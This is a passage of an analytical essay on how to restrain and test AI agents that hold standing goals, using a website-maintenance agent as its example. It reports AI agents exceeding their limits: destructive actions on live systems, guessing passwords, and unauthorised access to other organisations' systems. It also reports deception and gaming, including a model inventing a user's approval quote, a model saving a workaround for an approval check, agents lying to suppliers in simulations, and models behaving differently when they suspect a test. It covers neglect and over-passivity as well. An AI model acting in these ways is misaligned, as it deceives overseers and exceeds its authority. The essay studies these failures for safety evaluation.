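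### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with either penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would have become unreachable once the customer ate it. A website agent with this baseline would have a reason to block a redesign of the booking page, and the longer it ran, the more ordinary changes it would have reason to block.

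The second candidate is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Changes made by other people don't count against the agent, since they would have happened anyway. But an unattended site with a 1 percent chance of failing each day, as in the earlier shutdown example, has a 74 percent chance of still being up after a month and a 2.6 percent chance after a year. Without the agent, the company would have hired an engineer by then, and the engineer would have made changes too. The baseline therefore becomes a guess about what the company would have done without the agent, and the guess gets worse every month.

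This baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In the vase world, the agent took the vase off the belt and collected its reward. From then on it lost points at every step because the vase was broken in the baseline world, so it put the vase back. A website agent that earns a point for every good day has a continuing reason to keep the site up, but not to preserve what the site produces. Suppose the penalty counts records in the company's database, and each day's bookings add 0.002 points to the penalty on every later day. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.999 would gain about 2 points, the reward for two good days, by deleting one day's bookings.

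Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability avoided this behaviour when travel time didn't count. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so the agent received no penalty and had nothing to offset. That version might suit upkeep fairly well, since it penalizes lost data but not restarts, but it still requires guessing what the company would be like without the agent.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The penalty for each change applies only once, so the agent has no reason to undo the change later. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility behaved well in all three main worlds.

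This comparison handles slow effects poorly. Suppose the website agent turns off the nightly log clean-up to make the site faster, which will fill the disk in 90 days. The next day will be almost the same whether or not the clean-up is on. By the time the disk is full, it is also full in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for filling it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent disables an off-switch one step early. The penalty before scaling is 1 under this comparison, but 1/(1 − γ) under a comparison with actual shutdown, which is 1,000 if γ is 0.999.

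The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compare these two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, but give less weight to steps further away. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.99, lasting damage that begins on day 90 counts for 40 percent of its full weight. With a γ of 0.9, it counts for less than 0.01 percent. Both methods need a good model of the future. Programmers could supply a perfect one for the grid worlds, but nobody has one for a company's servers.

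Penalizing side effects by comparison with doing nothing also misses damage that inaction would have caused anyway, a problem that matters more for upkeep than for most jobs. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. A server that needs regular attention is in much the same position. If a shared disk will fill up tonight and corrupt the reporting team's tables, the agent can delete those tables without penalty.

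### One penalty against years of benefit

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for a change but collects the benefit every day. When an action only takes abilities away, the AUP penalty cannot exceed λ, which was 0.67 in most of the experiments by Turner and colleagues. That was large enough to matter there because reaching the goal earned only one point. For a website agent with a γ of 0.999 that earns a point per good day, one extra minute of availability a day is worth 0.69 points in total, more than the largest such penalty. An agent with a γ of 0.9 would need an extra hour and three quarters a day.

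The company could raise λ. Suppose taking over the reporting team's database would add 14 minutes of availability a day, worth about 10 points to the patient agent, and would shift its auxiliary abilities by 10 percent. To deter the takeover, λ has to be about 100. But if an ordinary restart shifts those abilities by 1 percent, every restart then carries a penalty of 1 point. When the site goes down and an engineer would fix it within an hour, restarting it gains the agent only 0.04 points, so the agent leaves the site down.

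Since almost every action changes something, the company might instead ignore any action that shifts abilities by 1 percent or less, which would allow restarts without penalty. However, an agent that takes ten such actions a day can shift abilities as much each day as it would by taking over the database, with no limit on the total. A yearly limit would cap the total, but if it were 100 percent, ten restarts a day would use it up in ten days and leave the site without maintenance until the next year.

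*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts λ while the agent runs, so the company doesn't have to guess it in advance. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the total can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. At one undesirable outcome per 1,000 actions, an agent that acts ten times a day causes about 37 in ten years, and the low average rate doesn't prevent one of them from being the loss of the database.

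### What developers ask of language models

Developers of language models mostly describe restraint in words. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Spec, the assistant should also consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents often have to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The goal "Keep the booking website available" leaves out nearly all the details, so the agent has to make many such judgements, often at night when nobody is there to answer questions.

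The best sources on measured behaviour are system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model takes destructive actions on live systems. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the results, the failure rate was 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The fall is large, but these are different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training for restraint.

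In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Explaining the rules more clearly may therefore not be enough to prevent them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, has mixed results. The model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. It was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, though less willing than Mythos 5. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.)

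Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, the program that approves commands was down, and a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it as a skill for later use. The second case is more worrying for an agent with a standing goal, because later runs could reuse the workaround.

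If a website agent gave 1,000 responses a day and circumvented a restriction in 0.01 percent of them, it would do so about once every ten days, though its work differs from that of Anthropic's staff.

### Rewarding the agent for handing back the job

Training can also make agents less restrained. Some of Mythos 5.1's training exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it the password. The model was rewarded for completing the task, and it could do so by guessing a common password. Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks without this flaw. Every production model it tested tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20 percent of runs.

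Anthropic audited these computer-use exercises and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. It temporarily removed those from future training and added exercises that discourage such behaviour. The rates above predate these changes. The risk also extends to real systems. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

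An agent that maintains a website will often find that a repair requires access it doesn't have, so its training needs to include tasks where the right response is to stop and report. Suppose a successful repair earns 1 point, guessing a password works 30 percent of the time, and an authorised repair, where one exists, works 80 percent of the time. A reward between 0.3 and 0.8 points for reporting then leads the agent to make authorised repairs when it can and report when it can't. With a smaller reward it guesses passwords, and with a larger one it reports faults it could have repaired.

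If guessing works 90 percent of the time, no single reward for reporting can both prevent guessing and keep the agent working. The reward would have to be more than 0.9 points to prevent guessing and less than 0.8 to keep the agent working. Trainers would then have to either penalize guessing, which requires them to notice it, or reward reports only in exercises that have no authorised solution. The second option is feasible in training because the trainers design the exercises, but it is harder on a live website, where often nobody knows yet whether an authorised repair exists.

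### Leaving a healthy site alone

The agent also has to learn when to do nothing. Training exercises usually contain a problem to solve, but most of the website agent's wake-ups may be false alarms. Suppose a diagnostic check detects every real fault but also flags 5 percent of healthy sites. If 95 percent of the training exercises contain a fault, 99.7 percent of flagged sites have one, and the agent learns to act on a flag immediately. If only 1 percent of real wake-ups involve a fault, just 17 percent of flagged sites have one, and an agent that acts on every flag makes about five unnecessary repairs out of every six. Trainers could correct this by including many exercises in which the agent earns its reward by checking the site and going back to sleep.

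A penalty for every action would also reduce unnecessary repairs, but it has to be small. Suppose a restart saves a quarter of a good day if the fault is real, because an engineer would otherwise take six hours to arrive. With a penalty of 0.05 points, the agent restarts the site when it thinks a fault is more than 20 percent likely, so it would look for more evidence after a flag that is right 17 percent of the time. That seems sensible. With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and the agent ignores a warning that is 70 percent likely to be real, even though acting on it would save more than four hours on average.

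### The agent that neglects its job

Turner and colleagues saw an extreme case of neglect in grid worlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Reaching the goal therefore earned 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never reached it. An agent with a standing goal doesn't face that exact problem, because a repair doesn't end its job, but a heavy penalty can make it just as passive, as in the calculation with restarts.

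Asking permission can also cause neglect, even when the agent's goal is to help. In the error-budget example, ten-minute outages take up an average of 15 of the 43 minutes allowed each month. If the agent has to wait half an hour for an engineer to approve each restart, the average rises to 60 minutes and the site misses its target. If the agent instead asks only before irreversible steps, and one outage in ten needs such a step, the average is 19.5 minutes. The company then loses little availability, provided the agent can tell which steps are irreversible.

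Better judgement can reduce both kinds of failure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially compared with Opus 4.7, and so did refusals of harmless requests. This is encouraging, because a model that had only become more timid would have refused more. But neither measure covers neglect, which can be harder to notice than a refusal. The user who made a request can see that it was refused, but if a website agent stops checking the disk, the company may not find out until the disk is full.

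The baseline causes some neglect. If trainers compare each action with doing nothing, an agent that lets the site fail has changed nothing and gets no penalty, however much damage the failure does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but note that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. It may be easier for a single website. The company could compare the agent's choices with what its basic restart script would have done. The agent would then get no penalty for routine restarts, but would still get one for taking over a database. If the penalty counted changes in both directions, the agent would also be penalized for leaving a crashed site down.

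## Testing whether an agent stays within bounds over time

Before a company leaves an agent in charge of its booking website for years, it will want evidence that the agent maintains the site without exceeding its scope. The company can test the agent on a copy of the site or supervise it on the real one. Either method can reveal that the agent has exceeded its scope, but because the record is finite, it can't prove that the agent never will.

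### Two worlds that look alike

The theorem by Yang, Littman and Carbin about "always" goals shows where this difficulty comes from. It concerns a standard guarantee for learning algorithms called "probably approximately correct". The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience it needs may grow only moderately (polynomially) as the environment gets larger or as ε and δ get smaller. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can offer this guarantee in every environment if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a path meets it.

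The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose the website agent has to run one of two backup programs, A or B, every day, and its goal is never to lose the company's data. In one environment, A has a small daily chance p of completing a permanent safe copy, and B has the same chance of destroying the data. In the other environment, the programs are swapped. Otherwise, neither program has any effect. An agent that always runs the right program never loses the data, while one that always runs the wrong program is certain to lose it eventually.

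Until one of the rare events happens, the agent can only guess which world it is in. The chance that it has seen neither event after N days is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 74 percent after 300 days if p is 0.001. (The theorem lets the agent reset the world during training, so losing the data at that stage does no lasting harm.) Yang and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

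steps. With δ at 0.05, that is about 230 days if p is 0.01, 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be as small as we like, no finite number of days is enough for every such pair of worlds.

The same argument applies to every goal that isn't finitary, because each has a path whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For "always available", an endless series of good days is such a path. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on a small version of the two worlds, and the amount of experience the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

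One way out is to limit the goal to a finite window, so that an event too rare to learn about is also too rare to make much difference. If p is 0.0001, the wrong backup program has only a 0.3 percent chance of destroying the data within 30 days. Discounting weakens the goal in a similar way, with the same result. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wrong guess reduces the value of the future from 10 good days to 9.99.

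Another option is to assume more about the environment. If the company knew that no relevant event had a daily chance below 0.001, about 3,000 days would give the agent a 95 percent chance of telling the two worlds apart. But nobody knows such a minimum for a real website, where a flood or a new kind of attack may be much rarer. An algorithm can also offer a best-effort guarantee by reporting the smallest ε it could achieve in the time available, but that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

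### What 300 clean days show

The theorem is about learning a policy, but a company that tests a finished agent has a similar problem and can put a number on it. Suppose the agent works for 300 days without a violation, and every day has the same independent chance h of one. The 95 percent upper bound on h is the value at which a record this clean would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

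This gives an h of about 1 percent a day. At that rate, the agent has a 2.6 percent chance of going a year without a violation. Its true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean days don't rule out a rate this high. The table shows how slowly the bound improves.

| Clean days so far | Upper bound on daily violations | Chance of a clean year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 34% |
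| 3,650 | 0.082% | 74% |
| 21,317 | 0.014% | 95% |

The last row is more than 58 years. The company could accumulate that much running time sooner by running many copies of the agent at once, but the result depends on how it divides the time among them. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.0001 on the agent's first day, 0.0002 on its second and so on, because the agent accumulates notes and passwords. If the company tests 300 fresh copies for one day each, it has a 97 percent chance of seeing no violation, but a single copy that runs for a year has about a 0.1 percent chance of committing none.

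Counting whole runs is therefore better than counting days. If 59 copies of the agent each complete a simulated year without a violation, the 95 percent confidence lower bound on the chance of a year without violations is 0.05^(1/59), or about 95 percent. This holds even if each day depends heavily on the days before it, as long as the copies are independent and the simulation resembles the real job.

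*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) gives some evidence that short tests miss failures. The study tested agents on the same 180 scenarios twice, first with up to four exchanges with a simulated attacker, then with up to ten. In the long-horizon instability category, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent. This doesn't show that the agents became less safe as the test went on, because the longer test gave them more chances to fail. If every exchange had carried the same independent risk, the share would have risen further, to about 92 percent.

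Test evidence also goes out of date. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, an agent that stores information is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed it. The paper reviews 240 testing practices and concludes that they can't support broad claims about such systems, though mature methods could support narrower ones. The company might claim only that the agent stays on the booking server for its first 30 days, with a particular model, set of tools and starting notes. The paper also recommends setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

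### A test for standing goals

A test that only measures availability would give full marks to an agent that took over the reporting team's database. The company could instead build a copy of its servers, play back several months of scripted events and record everything the agent does. Five measures would cover the main concerns about standing goals:

1. Work when X already holds. Testers count the changes the agent makes on days without a fault. They should also include some necessary upkeep, such as a certificate that is about to expire, so that an agent that does nothing fails.
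2. Standing down. Testers measure the time, and count the changes, between an order to stop and the last action by the agent or anything it has started. They should give the order on a quiet day in some runs and in the middle of a repair in others. Clean-up steps agreed in advance don't count against the agent.
3. Resources and permissions. Every week, testers record the agent's credit, servers, passwords and helpers. They could double the traffic for a month and then reduce it again, to see whether the agent gives back what it no longer needs.
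4. Systems touched. Testers keep a running list of every system the agent has changed and mark those outside its scope. If the list keeps growing while the job stays the same, the agent's work is spreading.
5. Reporting. Some faults should have no authorised solution. Testers measure how often the agent reports these without leaving its scope. Each should have a counterpart that the agent is allowed to repair, so that an agent can't do well by reporting everything.

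To find out whether the standing goal itself makes a difference, testers need a matched pair of instructions. In half the runs, they tell the agent, "Keep the booking website available until 5 p.m. on 30 June. Send a cost report on 30 June." In the other half, they leave out "until 5 p.m. on 30 June". The request for a cost report ensures that both versions mention the date. The model, tools and events are the same for both versions. Testers compare only what happens before the deadline, because the agent with the standing goal would otherwise have more time to do something wrong.

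The clearest comparison is between responses to the stop order early and late in the month. An agent with the finite task would lose 28 good days if stopped on the evening of 2 June, but only one if stopped on the evening of 29 June. An agent with the standing goal and a discount factor of 0.999 would lose the equivalent of 999 on either date. If the length of the job causes resistance, agents with the finite task should stop more readily late in the month than early, while those with the standing goal should behave the same on both dates. If both groups change by the same amount, the cause is probably something else, such as the longer history in their notes.

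Such a comparison needs many runs. Suppose the agent leaves its scope in 5 percent of runs with the finite task and in 10 percent of runs with the standing goal. Testers would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. They could add a third version, in which someone renews a one-week task every Friday, to see whether splitting up the job helps.

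### Agents that have to wait

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents wait for an event. Its 100 tasks run on imitations of popular websites, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. A typical task is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

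Each agent had one of two tools for waiting. The "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a chosen time. The "wait_for" tool checks the page every second and calls the language model only when something has changed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Measure | With "wait_for" | With "sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, 10-minute version | 75% | 68% |
| Tasks passed where the event never happens | 95% | 70% |
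| Tasks passed, 40-minute version | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task, 40-minute version | $0.48 | $4.65 |

When GPT-5.4 failed a task in which the event never happened, it had stopped watching too early, sometimes while recognizing that the event hadn't happened. A website agent that did this would be neglecting its job rather than exceeding its scope. The benchmark is less suited to detecting unnecessary work. In one task, the agent is supposed to watch for unread messages without opening any conversations, because the senders would see that someone had read them. An agent that opened every conversation would still pass under the scoring rule for that kind of task if it contacted the user after the event.

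The difference between the tools also shows that a test result applies to a model together with its harness, the program around it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists how to divide credit between the two as an open problem. It also warns that trainers and testers may share a mistaken idea of progress. For example, if trainers penalized the website agent for each change on a quiet day, it might learn to combine ten changes into one script. A test that counted changes the same way would miss this.

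### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, has some of the longest simulations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. It has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and deal with problems such as late deliveries. Epoch AI says a run covers many millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

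Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results from six runs per model, each starting with $500, and describes the misconduct found in the agents' records.

| Model | Average final balance | Dealings with suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied and hid duplicate shipments |
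| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied about prices and agreed terms |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. The final balance doesn't show such lies. Lying also wasn't necessary for the best result, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without it. But even if none of the six runs contains a lie, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a lie in the next run is 39 percent.

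Grok 4.7 recorded its practice of hiding duplicate shipments as a policy in its notes. The website agent similarly saved "Stop the report" for later runs. A year-long simulation can show such behavior spreading to later decisions, which a test of a single decision would miss.

The test also provides some evidence about scope. In a version where several agents run competing machines, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and tried to do business beyond the retail operation it was responsible for, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that customer refunds totaled only $8.54. Opus 5.5 behaved better in one respect, rejecting collusion each of the roughly thirty times it considered it.

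These agents had a goal that lasted one year and rewarded more money without limit. An agent that only has to keep a website up might gather fewer resources, so we can't tell from these results how a standing goal affects resource gathering.

*YC-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated start-up for a year and limits their context to the last 20 turns. An agent will repeat the mistake of dealing with clients who have cheated it unless it writes down who they are. Testers could use the same design to test scope by stating a limit once at the start and checking whether the agent's notes still contain it later.

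### Real shops and real money

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with six models and more than 500 users. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs staff could do physical work for a fee.

Real operation can expose failures that a short test would miss. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a shop policy that it had written and then forgotten.

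In a newer test, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Based on figures from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 with 11 sales, and Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 with one sale. Profit alone therefore can't distinguish restraint from neglect. A website test has the same problem if the site stays up without any work, which is another reason to include upkeep that the agent can't skip.

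The table compares the five proposed measures with the closest tests.

| Measure | Closest tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Work when X already holds | *SentinelBench* | Unnecessary changes |
| Standing down | *SURVAIVAL* | Jobs that last for months |
| Resources and permissions | *Vending-Bench 2* | Permissions, and goals that don't reward more money |
| Systems touched | *Overeager Coding Agents* | Many runs with the same notes |
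| Reporting | *ScopeBench*, *Instrumental Choices* | Standing goals |

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise classifies most current evaluations as tests of bounded tasks. Ding and colleagues report that hardly any of the benchmarks they reviewed for agents with lasting memory test recovery from a bad memory, and none combines this with real actions and a privacy limit. Testers could add a false note to an agent's memory, such as "The reporting team has approved all schedule changes", and measure how long the agent takes to check it and undo anything it did as a result.

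### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it realizes it is in a simulation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. If a website agent's violation rate were lower in tests than in real work by the same ratio as Fable 5.2's, an upper bound of 1 percent a day in tests would correspond to almost 5 percent in use.

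Anthropic's own audits suggest that evaluation awareness is common. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

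An agent that suspects it is being tested can score worse as a result. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 recognized *Vending-Bench 2* and remembered details from its paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model took it for a trap, and it suspected that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed bulk discounts and finished 12th. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. A website agent that thought an outage was staged might also be slow to repair it.

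An agent is more likely to recognize a test in a long simulation, because it has more time to notice something artificial. If each simulated day has a 1 percent chance of revealing the test, the agent has a 97 percent chance of finding out within a year. Testers can tell the agent about the test in half the runs and compare the results, as peralice did. A large difference would be a warning that the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, but a small one could also mean that the agent recognized the test without being told.

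More realistic material should help. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes how the histories of real shops, cafes and radio stations can become repeatable tests. The company running the website agent could copy the agent's notes and logs after six months of real work and start 59 simulated runs from there. This would test an agent with a long history without a six-month wait for each run. However, because all the runs would share that history, they would provide little evidence about agents whose first six months had gone differently.

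### What long runs cost

Simulated time is fairly cheap. A year of *Vending-Bench 2* costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 59 simulated years would cost about $6,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $48,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The matched pair's 860 year-long runs would cost about $90,000 with GPT-6 Sol or $700,000 with GPT-6 Astra. One-month runs would save money, but they would reveal less about what builds up over a year.

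Testing in real time is more of a problem. If a website's software responds only at normal speed, a year-long test takes a year, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. Waiting can also be expensive. In the 40-minute version of *SentinelBench*, GPT-5.4 with the "sleep" tool cost $4.65 per task, or about $61,000 for a year of continuous watching at the same rate. With the "wait_for" tool, costs stayed fairly stable regardless of the wait. This is another reason to leave the watching to a simple monitor, both in tests and in use.

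A simplified simulation may leave out the events that matter. If testers script 50 kinds of fault, 59 simulated years without a violation show how the agent handles those faults, but not how it would handle a dispute between two engineers that nobody thought to include.

### Monitoring the real job

Once the agent is at work, the company can keep collecting evidence from real situations. It can record the same five measures every week, using logs that the agent can't change. Monitoring can shorten reversible violations, but it can't undo the leak of a password. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised change on 0.1 percent of days, and each change lasts until the next review finds it. Such changes would be in place for a total of about 1.3 days a year on average with weekly reviews, compared with about 67 days with a single review at the end of each year.

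The statistical bound depends on what share of violations the monitor catches. If it misses half, the upper bound on the violation rate after 300 days without an alarm is 2 percent a day instead of 1 percent. At 2 percent a day, the chance of a year without violations is below 0.1 percent. The company can check its monitor by having an engineer make harmless unauthorised changes and counting how many the monitor detects.

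Some of the measures depend on events that may rarely happen on their own, such as an order to stop. The company could hold drills in which it tells the agent to stand down for ten minutes while the basic restart script maintains the site. After 12 successful monthly drills, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is 22 percent. After a year of successful weekly drills, it is 5.6 percent. An agent that learns to expect to resume work after ten minutes may still resist a permanent shutdown, so the company shouldn't always tell it how long the stop will last.

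The company also has to decide when old evidence no longer counts. A new model, a new password or a different waiting tool can change what the agent does. After such a change, the company should repeat the simulated runs and restart its count of clean days.
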